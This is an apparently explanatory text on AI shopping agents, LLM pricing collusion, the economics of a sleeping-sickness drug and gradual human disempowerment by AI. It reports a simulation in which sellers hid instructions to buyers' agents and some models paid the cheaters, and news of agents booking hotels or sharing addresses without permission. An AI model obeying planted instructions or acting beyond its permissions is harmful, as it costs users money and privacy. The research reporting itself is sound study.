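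Some of these users may have been right about their own interests, since other research by De Freitas has found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. But Small notes that OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. The company retired the model against the wishes of its most devoted customers, and the courts may have influenced that decision as much as the market did.

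Businesses that buy AI for their own work have better reasons to want frankness. A software firm can run the code a model writes, so it soon discovers whether the model was right to call the code finished. Praise for a faulty program costs the firm money. The firm can also compare several models on its own tasks before choosing one. As more of the industry's revenue comes from such customers, developers should have more reason to make models accurate, though a company can still sell one version to programmers and a more agreeable one to everyone else.

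A business that uses a model to write advertisements is in a different position, because any deception harms the people who read them. Such a business might well prefer the version of Llama that won more sales. Developers have done little to prevent this. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models, the company's system rejected the campaign speeches as unsafe but accepted the sales pitches.

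## AI shopping agents: when software chooses for the buyer

An AI shopping agent is an AI system that searches, compares, bargains or buys on a person's behalf. A traveller might ask one for a suitcase under $80 that fits beneath an aeroplane seat. The agent searches for one, reads listings and reviews, and picks a suitcase. Some agents leave her to place the order, while others enter her address, pay with a card she has connected, and track the delivery through her email.

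AI shopping agents could correct several weaknesses in consumer choice. They can detect subscriptions that nobody has used for months, add the cost of electricity to the price of a bulb, and keep comparing products after a person would get bored. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) quotes Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor, who calls agents "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are".

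In the coffee example, Beck took three years to start losing money because few customers compared its coffee with Arbor's. If agents compared the two coffees for everybody every month, Beck would lose all its customers in the first month, and monthly consumer surplus would rise from £4,500 to £6,000. But if Arbor's coffee contained the hidden pesticide and the agents missed it, surplus would fall from £2,000 to £1,000 just as fast. An agent is more likely than a shopper to find a laboratory report on the residue. Whether it then picks the right coffee depends on what it looks for and who can influence it.

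### How much agents were buying in late 2026

Many people use AI to research purchases, but few let it pay. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had handled $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025. Link handles only part of Stripe's agent sales, so agents' share of Stripe's payments is higher than these figures suggest, but almost certainly still tiny.

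Agent sales are growing very fast, but from a base near zero. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company's own network of shops, reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that agents placed only about 500 of the 320 million trips and orders that Uber handled in the last week of October. It also reports that more than half of the buyers who used Link's agent wallet had bought through it again, which suggests that early users are fairly satisfied.

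Some companies publish much larger figures. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) describes the software firm Salesforce's claim that its agents "influenced" 20% of its clients' orders during the 2025 sales. Influencing an order is much less than placing it, and little outside evidence supported the claim.

An agent that pays has to show the shop that a real person authorised the purchase. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a common standard for such sales, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google has standards of its own. According to Forter, only 20% of agent orders went through a commerce protocol in the week of Black Friday. OpenAI first let people buy directly in ChatGPT, then left checkout to retailers, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*. The company has since launched a ChatGPT wallet that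 pays through the retailers' own checkouts, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

Shops also disagree about whether to allow agents. Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed them, but Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's popular new agent, in September 2026. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. These worries have some basis. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (KPBS, 2026) mentions agents that, without permission, booked a hotel or sent a user's home address to a stranger.

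But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. The Daily Upside forecasts that Amazon will earn nearly $84 billion from advertising in 2026, much of it from merchants who pay to appear higher in its search results. Amazon also runs its own shopping assistant, and it is fighting the AI company Perplexity in court over an agent that shops through a browser. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that an appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in August 2026 but did not settle the dispute. If large shops can block all agents but their own, no agent will be able to compare products across all of them, and the agent with the most information about each shop will belong to that shop.

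### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Even an agent with access to every shop has to guess what its user wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) starts from the first welfare theorem. Agents that can search at length with little effort bring real markets closer to the conditions the theorem assumes. But nobody can spell out all their preferences in advance, so an agent will sometimes make choices its user wouldn't want.

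These mistakes can leave a user with the wrong goods even if prices don't change. When many agents make mistakes, prices can also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices stay accurate if each buyer is too small to affect them and the agents' errors are independent and average zero.

Suppose growers have 4,000 kilos of coffee to sell to 1,000 households. Each household wants 12 kilos a year, minus one kilo for every £1 in the price per kilo. At £8 a kilo, each wants 4 kilos, and the growers sell everything. The table shows what happens if the households' agents order a kilo too much or too little at each price.

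| Agents' errors | Price of a kilo | What each household gets | Its consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £8 | 4 kilos | £8.00 |
| Half order a kilo too much, half a kilo too little | £8 | 5 or 3 kilos | £7.50 |
| All order a kilo too much | £9 | 4 kilos | £4.00 |
| All order a kilo too little | £7 | 4 kilos | £12.00 |

In the second row the errors cancel out, so the price doesn't change. Each household still loses 50p, because it has a kilo it valued at less than £8 or lacks one it valued at at least £8. Real errors would not split so evenly. If each agent's error depended on a coin toss, total orders would typically be off by about 30 kilos, which would move the price by about 3p.

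In the third row each agent makes an error of the same size, but the households lose eight times as much. The agents bid against each other for more coffee and push the price up to £9, although an extra kilo is still worth only £8 to anyone. Here the growers gain the money that the households lose. In the longer run, a grower who can produce an extra kilo for £8.50 will do so, and the economy will waste 50p on it.

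The last row shows that errors can even help buyers. If every agent orders too little, growers have to cut the price to sell their crop. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. The gain would shrink if growers responded by planting less coffee.

Shopping agents seem more likely than people to make the same errors. Two shoppers who misjudge a coffee have usually read different things and have different tastes, but their agents may run on the same model. Even rival developers train similar models on much of the same text, according to Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*. They expect agents' demand to vary less than people's, though they offer no new data. Agents may also copy each other. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, cite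 evidence that agents with low confidence change their choices when other agents seem sure. A seller who finds a phrase that sways one copy of a model can also use it on all the others.

### What agents pick from a page of eight products

The size and direction of these errors depend on the model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI models in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. In each trial, a model looked at the page and chose something suitable "for a typical person". The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how each affected the choice. Two of the five researchers work for an AI company, MyCustomAI.

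The first tests had one right answer. When the products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. Small differences in quality were harder. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger, and the latest ones almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand.

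The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. A product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices. The table, calculated from the researchers' estimates, shows how often each model would pick a product from its most and least favoured positions if all eight products were identical. An unbiased agent would pick each one 12.5% of the time.

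| Model | Favourite position | Chosen | Least favourite position | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 chose the product, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price and still sell as much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise its price by only about 17%. People also favour the top of a page, but the study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it can't show whether delegating the choice reduces or increases this bias.

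Labels also affected what the models chose. A model that would normally choose a product 10% of the time chose it only 8% to 9% of the time when it carried a "Sponsored" tag. With an "Overall Pick" tag, which marks the shop's own recommendation, the rate rose to 19.9% for GPT-4.1, 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gives shops an incentive to sell their recommendations instead of openly labelled advertising.

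In a market made up of such agents, a firm's sales would depend on which model was popular. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands sold nothing. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. Sellers would have seen a sudden change in demand without any change in customers' tastes.

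Allouah and colleagues then gave one seller an AI system that had access to competitors' sales and rewrote the description of a single product, with instructions not to invent features. In three-quarters of cases, the new description made no clear difference. In the rest, the gains were large. One iPhone case's share rose by 23.6 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer, and one mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was. The average gain across all categories was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buyer model.

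The product, its price and its ratings stayed the same, so the extra sales came entirely from the wording. Clearer wording can help a buyer find what she needs, and the study can't distinguish that benefit from manipulation. If every seller rewrote its descriptions, their gains might cancel out. But sellers can test thousands of versions on a copy of the buyer's agent before publishing one, which they could never do with a human customer.

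Developers have since replaced these models, and later evidence is mixed. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that agents chose the first option listed in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. For price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the product's price, so position mattered mainly as a tiebreaker. For Amazon's small Nova Micro model and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was worth more than 80% of the price.

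In a Visa test in late 2026, 22 agents each made 15 purchases of a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs, according to iProUP. Visa sells security for such payments. iProUP gives no comparable figure for people shopping without an agent.

### Long lists and weak bargainers

A page of eight products is an easy test for software that could, in theory, compare thousands. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market in which AI models acted as agents for 100 customers who wanted restaurant meals or home repairs and 300 businesses that offered them. The agents could search, ask and answer questions, receive offers and pay.

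When an ideal search tool brought up the right businesses, the best models came close to the best possible outcome. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced total consumer surplus from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5 and from about 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as good quality and would push businesses to compete on speed.

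The researchers also let some businesses cheat, for instance by inventing credentials or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every trick, while GPT-4o and some smaller models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses when the messages contained hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model, also coped worst with long lists, and a customer choosing between agents would have found it hard to learn either fact. The customers and businesses were artificial, however, and the customers' wishes were much simpler than real people's.

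In Project Deal, Anthropic tested AI agents in a market with real buyers, sellers and goods. It gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees' agents then bargained with each other without consulting them. In the version of the market that Anthropic honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

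Anthropic also ran versions in which it randomly gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each and got better prices, by roughly $2.50 an item, when a typical deal was worth around $20. Yet both groups rated their deals about equally fair.

This was a small experiment among colleagues with little at stake, but it suggests a serious problem for the argument about buyers. Someone whose agent pays $22 for a lamp doesn't see that a better agent would have got it for $19.50. If users can't tell good bargainers from bad ones, competition between agents won't favour the good ones, and people who can afford the best models will gain at everyone else's expense without others noticing.

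Users might try to compensate by telling their agents to bargain hard. In Project Deal such instructions made no clear difference, but agents that followed them strictly could block sales that would benefit both sides. Suppose a bicycle is worth £60 to its owner and £100 to a buyer, so a sale would create a gain of £40. If each tells their agent to hold out for £30 of that gain, no price will be acceptable to both agents, and the sale won't happen. Hadfield and Koh warn that the ease of designing an agent's preferences could cause a race to the bottom of this kind.

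### Pricing software that learns not to compete

Sellers can also let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each firm's program kept a score for every price it might charge, given what both firms had charged in the previous round. It usually charged the price with the highest score but sometimes tried another at random, and it adjusted the scores based on the resulting profits. The random trials became rarer over time.

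Each unit cost the firms 1 to supply. If they had competed normally, both would have charged about 1.47, and if they had merged, about 1.92. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate, but on average they captured about 85% of the extra profit a merger would have brought. If both firms charged the same price, that price would be about 1.77, or 20% above the competitive level.

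The programs kept prices up by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, its rival cut its price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back over several rounds. The programs did this without the treaty, laboratory and system of fines that the Phoebus lampmakers had needed to discipline each other.

But the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,000 years if prices were set daily. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the real market might behave differently. Hadfield and Koh also describe research by Abada and Lambin suggesting that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting too early, and that making them explore more lowers prices.

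Large language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each received the market's history, its own earlier notes and instructions to maximise long-run profit, but no suggestion to collude. Prices settled above the competitive level, and the models' notes often mentioned the danger of a price war. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting a rival usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. A shopkeeper could therefore raise prices with an innocent-looking instruction and not know why.

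German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Many started using pricing software around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no record of which stations had bought it, so they identified likely users by looking for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals. In a 2020 version of their study, profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at adopters without a local competitor.

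Where only two stations competed, margins didn't change if just one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear. This pattern would be expected if the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should also have gained, but they didn't. However, the researchers had to guess which stations used the software, and those that did might have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers tried to allow for such differences by using the adoption decisions of each brand's head office.

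Shopping agents compare every price and so make customers quicker to leave an expensive seller, which normally pushes prices down. But a price cut attracts customers only until rivals match it. If rivals' software matches every cut within seconds, the first seller to cut gains almost nothing, however quickly shopping agents respond. Competition law offers limited protection because it generally forbids agreements between firms, and two pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

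### Keeping the person as the selector

A user can improve an agent's choices by stating what matters to her. When Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and put price first, the models became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" tag. But the instruction to ignore position barely reduced their position bias, which also persisted when the researchers gave the models a plain text list instead of a web page.

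Having an agent shuffle the listings before choosing might work better than giving it an instruction, because its bias towards certain positions would no longer favour the same seller every time. Individual users would still get some poor choices, but those errors would be independent and would tend to cancel out across the market, as Hadfield and Koh's analysis requires. Shuffling can't remove a shared preference for a brand or a style of description. To reveal such preferences, Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how strongly each agent responds to price, position, ratings and endorsements. Auditors would have to repeat the tests after every update, since a single update reversed Gemini's preferences.

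Audits would also need to cover who pays for the agent. Meta's Muse, which passed 10 million active users in November 2026, is free, and ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) reports that purchase fees are expected to be its main source of income. An agent that earns 3% of each sale would make its developer $3 if the user buys a $100 coat it recommends, and nothing if it advises her to keep her old one. Lawyers and trustees have a legal duty of loyalty that limits such conflicts. A similar duty for shopping agents could forbid secret commissions and require the agent to put the user's instructions ahead of its developer's income. This duty would be hard to enforce without audits, because a recommendation made to earn a fee can look the same as a mistake.

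In a survey that Digiday cites, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without their review. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Final approval protects people well against a wrong size or a surprise hotel booking, but less well against a biased shortlist, because someone who sees one suitcase can't know which others the agent passed over.

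An agent's sales talk can also influence a decision that a person makes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly picked some e-books to be "sponsored", then had people choose a book using either a chatbot or an ordinary search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the results from 2,012 participants, who chose the sponsored books substantially more often when the chatbot actively promoted them than when a search page only gave them a good position. Yet when the researchers later offered a choice between the book and $1, the persuaded group did not value their books significantly less. The steering may have done little harm because the books were about equally good, but the same technique could do far more harm with mortgages or medicines.

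A company that pays for its agent's errors has a reason to prevent them, but so far banks are pushing the cost towards customers. JPMorgan Chase has warned that people who share their login details with an agent could be liable for what it does with them, according to Engadget. Inc. Russia reports that from 24 November 2026 Wells Fargo's terms make customers responsible for the actions of agents they have authorised. Neither policy gives an agent's developer a reason to reduce its errors.

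## Whose money counts: a sleeping-sickness drug and a falling human share of spending

Even a shopping agent that never made a mistake could spend only the money its user had. In the 1990s, people with sleeping sickness had so little money that the company making their best medicine stopped producing it.

### The medicine and the face cream

Tsetse flies spread the parasite that causes sleeping sickness in rural Africa. The disease begins with fever and headaches, but later the parasite enters the brain, and without treatment the patient almost always falls into a coma and dies. For half a century doctors treated this late stage with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound. *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* (Eperon, Balasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports that 5% to 10% of patients had a severe brain reaction to the drug, which killed about half of those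 who had it. In some areas melarsoprol also failed to cure up to 30% of patients.

A safer alternative came out of cancer research. *The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* (Ebikeme, 2014) describes how eflornithine disappointed as a treatment for tumours but cured infected mice. In 1983 doctors in Brussels gave it to a woman from Zaire who was in a coma, and she woke up on the third day. American regulators approved it for sleeping sickness in 1990.

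Hoechst Marion Roussel, which then owned the drug, stopped making it in 1995 because it was unprofitable, according to *Supply of Sleeping Sickness Drugs Secured* (2001), a statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Ebikeme dates the end of production to 1999, but that may be when supplies ran out, since Gombe reports that almost none was left by then. MSF and the World Health Organization (WHO) looked for another manufacturer and found none.

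In 2000 Bristol-Myers Squibb began selling eflornithine in the United States as Vaniqa, a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. A tube cost $54, according to MSF.

The patients had not misjudged their interests. Curing them would have hurt nobody and would even have protected their neighbours, because flies pick up the parasite from infected people. The patients had no other seller to turn to, but only because they had too little money for any company to expect a profit from becoming one.

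The women who bought the cream did the patients no harm either, and their purchases helped bring the medicine back. Talks between MSF, WHO and the drug companies were going badly when an MSF pharmacist happened to see a tube of Vaniqa and recognised its ingredient, eflornithine. American television showed patients dying for lack of treatment, followed by the advertisement for the cream. In May 2001 Aventis, the successor to Hoechst Marion Roussel, agreed to give WHO enough eflornithine and two other sleeping-sickness drugs to meet the world's needs for five years. Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for part of the first year's eflornithine. The companies and WHO renewed the arrangement in 2006 and 2011.

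The drug bulletin Prescrire credits the cream's commercial success with reviving interest in production. Defenders of markets can fairly claim some credit, because companies hoping to sell cancer drugs and cosmetics to richer people paid for work that sleeping-sickness patients could never have financed. But this help depended on the drug also happening to slow hair growth. Even then, patients got the medicine as a gift after bad publicity, not because anyone had found a way to profit from selling it to them.

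MSF valued the gift at about $5 million a year, while experts thought a full control programme would cost $40 million. Eperon and colleagues add that Sanofi, which took over from Aventis, deducted the value of the drugs from its annual grant to WHO, so the programmes received less cash as they treated more people with the better drug. Eflornithine also required 56 infusions over two weeks, which few rural clinics could manage. In 2008, 51% of late-stage patients with the common form of the disease still received melarsoprol.

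Since then the treatment has become much easier. From 2009 doctors combined eflornithine with nifurtimox tablets, which reduced the number of infusions to 14. The current first choice, fexinidazole, is a ten-day course of pills, according to NPR's *A new drug could be the beginning of the end for sleeping sickness* (2026). Its likely successor, acoziborole, takes one day. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative developed it with Sanofi, and a European regulatory committee endorsed it in February 2026. HealthDay's *New Drug Could Boost Efforts to Wipe Out Sleeping Sickness* (2026) reports that it cured more than 95% of about 200 patients in a trial, and that Sanofi will donate it. In November 150 health workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo finished training to use it, according to allAfrica's *150 prestataires de santé formés au déploiement d'un nouveau traitement* (2026).

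Reported cases of sleeping sickness fell from nearly 40,000 in 1998 to fewer than 600 in 2024, according to KBC's *Breakthrough single-dose treatment for Sleeping Sickness gets EU nod*. That is a great success, but a company that depended on selling the cure would have lost almost all its customers.

### What a dollar is worth to different people

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare the more she already has. Logarithmic utility is a simple version of this assumption:

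welfare = ln(yearly spending)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, doubling a person's spending adds the same amount to their welfare, whether it goes from $500 to $1,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. One extra dollar adds roughly 1 divided by their spending, which is 0.002 for someone living on $500 a year and 0.00002 for someone living on $50,000. The dollar therefore adds 100 times as much to the poorer person's welfare, but a company earns the same from either of them.

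Suppose that a patient living on $500 a year would pay at most $250 for a cure, and that a woman living on $50,000 would pay at most $54 for a tube of cream. Measured by willingness to pay, the cure is worth about five times as much as the cream. By the formula, though, losing $250 would lower the patient's welfare by 0.69, and losing $54 would lower the richer woman's by 0.0011, so the cure is worth about 640 times as much.

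If the treatment costs $300 to make and deliver, no company can sell it to the patient at a profit. But six people living on $50,000 could cover this by giving $50 each. Together they would lose about 0.006, and the patient would gain 0.69.

The factor of 100 depends on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as spending rises. If it falls with the square root of spending, a dollar is worth only 10 times as much to the poorer person, and if it falls with the square, 10,000 times. The British Treasury's guidance on weighing costs and benefits assumes that the value falls a little faster than the logarithm implies, which gives a ratio of about 400. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that reported life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries. This supports the formula, though a survey can't show that one step on a ten-point scale means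 the same to everybody. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could compare two people's satisfactions, but only an extreme form of this doubt would imply that a cure for a fatal disease might be worth less than a tube of cream.

None of this need count against markets if someone else can correct the distribution of money. By the second welfare theorem, which needs somewhat stricter assumptions than the first, a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way. A government that worries about the poor can therefore give them money and let them choose what to buy. If the patients had had money, Hoechst Marion Roussel would have had a reason to keep making eflornithine without anyone having to embarrass it into doing so.

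The theorem assumes transfers that people can't influence by changing their behaviour. Real taxes depend on income, so they discourage some work. Under the logarithmic formula, this objection is modest. Even if half of every dollar were lost on the way from the rich taxpayer to the poor patient, the remaining 50 cents would still do 50 times as much good as the whole dollar would have done if the taxpayer had kept it.

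Eflornithine presents two harder problems. Eperon and colleagues think the market for sleeping-sickness drugs is too small to support competing manufacturers, so even patients with money might have faced a single seller with market power. No government had both the duty to help the patients and enough money to do it. Redistribution could have solved most of the problem cheaply, but only if someone with money was willing to pay for it.

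### When wages stop paying for the shopping

Sleeping-sickness patients had little influence on what drug companies made because they accounted for so little of the world's spending. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people in general could end up in a similar position as AI systems take over their work.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, in the United States. Labour's share, the part of GDP that goes to pay for work, has stayed near 60% there for over a century, although some other measures show it falling since about 2000. People spend most of what they earn, so companies depend on them both as workers and as customers.

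Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people can. Companies that kept employing people would lose business to those that didn't. Money that now goes to wages would go elsewhere, so people would buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. They would also lose the influence they have as workers, who can strike or refuse to work in a harmful industry. Ordinary competition between companies would be enough to cause all this, without any plot by AI systems.

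Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their purchasing power or even grow richer, but their share of the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

An example shows how one can turn into the other. Suppose total spending in an economy starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year. At first, people spend 70 of it and AI-run firms, which can also sell to each other, spend the other 30. The population stays constant, as do all prices except the rent on 100 hectares of farmland. People and firms each spend a tenth of their budget on land, so people's share of the land equals their share of total spending.

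| Year | Total spending | Human spending if it grows 4% a year | Human share of spending, and hectares people rent | The same if human spending stays at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 259 | 104 | 40 | 27 |
| 20 | 673 | 153 | 23 | 10 |
| 30 | 1,745 | 227 | 13 | 4 |

If human spending grows by 4% a year, it more than triples in 30 years. People have less land, but land takes only a tenth of their budget, so on the logarithmic formula they are much better off. This is relative disempowerment. Companies now get 87% of their revenue from other customers, and most new products will be for those customers.

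Kulveit and colleagues call such a fall in the human share of spending an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls. People would be spending 227 when they could have spent more than 1,200 with their original share. Someone who cares only whether people are better off than today could reasonably disagree.

The last column is harder to dismiss. Suppose people need 20 hectares to feed themselves. For a while they can rent that much by spending more than a tenth of their budget on land. If their spending stays at 70, the rent on 20 hectares exceeds their whole budget by year 36. If their spending grows by 4% a year, this happens in year 60. People reach this point when their share of spending drops to about 2.4%, even if they are spending several times as much as they do now. Relative disempowerment therefore becomes absolute if machines keep outbidding people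 for a necessity.

The example depends on strong assumptions. No large economy has grown by 10% a year for 60 years, and better farming could feed people from less land. The example also doesn't specify who collects the rent.

### Owning the machines, or taxing them

If people owned all the farmland in the example, they would receive a tenth of all spending, so the human share of spending would not need to fall below 10%. Owning the companies that run the AI systems would protect them even more, because labour's share of income could then fall to zero without people as a group losing any influence over what the economy produces.

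But people own very unequal amounts. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of company shares, and the poorer half hold about 1%. Suppose ten people each live on $50,000 a year, almost all of it from wages. Machines then double the economy's output. The one person who owns the machines now gets $955,000 a year, and the other nine get $5,000 each. The human share of spending is still 100%, but on the logarithmic formula the owner gains 2.9 and the other nine lose a total of 20.7. Sellers also now have good reason to attend mostly to the owner's wishes.

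An owner can also lose control of spending without losing her shares. If AI systems run a company and reinvest all its profits, they decide what it buys. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical warning from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that English landed aristocrats held a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is evidence for relative disempowerment more than for absolute, because many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations, although they did so under laws that people like themselves had helped to write.

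Governments could instead tax AI-run firms and pay everyone an income. The tax would not have to be high. In year 30 of the example's last column, AI-run firms spend 1,675 and people spend 70. A 10% tax on the firms' spending would raise 167 and more than triple what people can spend. As the machine economy grows, keeping people comfortable takes a smaller share of it.

Kulveit and colleagues include progressive taxes on AI revenue among their remedies but doubt that they would last. A government funded by taxes on workers needs those workers to be productive and cooperative, so it has reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often give them less say. A state that paid everyone's income out of taxes on AI would need very little from its people, who would rely on it for nearly everything. A country that taxed heavily might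 also fall behind others that did not.

Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another, because many live largely on state payments and politicians court their votes. But in both cases most working-age adults still have jobs, so neither shows what would happen if hardly anybody's work were needed. Eflornithine is a reason for caution. The $40 million a year that experts wanted was trivial for rich countries, yet MSF was still asking for most of it after the companies' donation.

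### Would buyers pay more for human work?

People could keep earning wages in an economy full of capable machines if buyers preferred things made by people. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in a small market for computer games.

In the summer of 2026 they asked 296 Americans to improve plain black-and-white games, such as one with falling blocks. Each participant gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions for rewriting the game and played the new version between rounds. Another 180 people, who worked in creative industries, did the same. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single paragraph of ideas and sent it to the same coding agent, with no human help and no chance to try the game and make revisions.

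Buyers tried each game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. As in the TikTok experiment, a randomly drawn price decided whether the deal went ahead, so buyers had no reason to misstate their figures. Human designers received the amount a buyer said she would pay.

In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. The creative professionals did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI, and buyers rated the AI's games as more creative than either group's. Both groups had expected to win.

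Some buyers knew whether a human or an AI had designed each game, and others did not. Across the pooled studies, buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive the money also had no detectable effect. Buyers who had to guess could not tell the two kinds of game apart.

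This is good evidence against a general preference for human work, but the test was narrow. An AI agent wrote the code for every game, so even the "human" games were partly machine-made. Buyers spent a few cents to play a stranger's game for a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that people might care more if they knew the maker, and that the results may not carry over to stars in fields such as music. People sometimes do care who does the work. Millions follow human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s, and many parents would want a human teacher even if software taught better.

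The experiment also points to a loss for designers that consumer surplus leaves out. More than 80% of them were at least moderately proud of their games, and 87.5% at least moderately enjoyed making them. A buyer who picks the AI's game gets a better minute of play and has no reason to consider what the work was worth to the person who would have done it.

Even a strong preference for human work would not keep people's incomes up by itself. Suppose people spend 70% of their money on things that other people make, and have no other source of income. If they spend 100 this year, they will have only 70 to spend next year, then 49, then 34. An extra 30 a year from shares or government payments would let them keep spending 100 a year. If they spent only 40% on human work, the same 30 would support spending of only 50 a year. The stronger the preference for human work, the more spending a given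 income from ownership or taxes can support.

### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose income they also lose political influence, which leads them to lose more income. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they underestimate how hard people would fight, because they leave out reactions that would slow this process. People who lose their jobs can organise, and voters frightened of AI can demand limits on it. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Workers who feel threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

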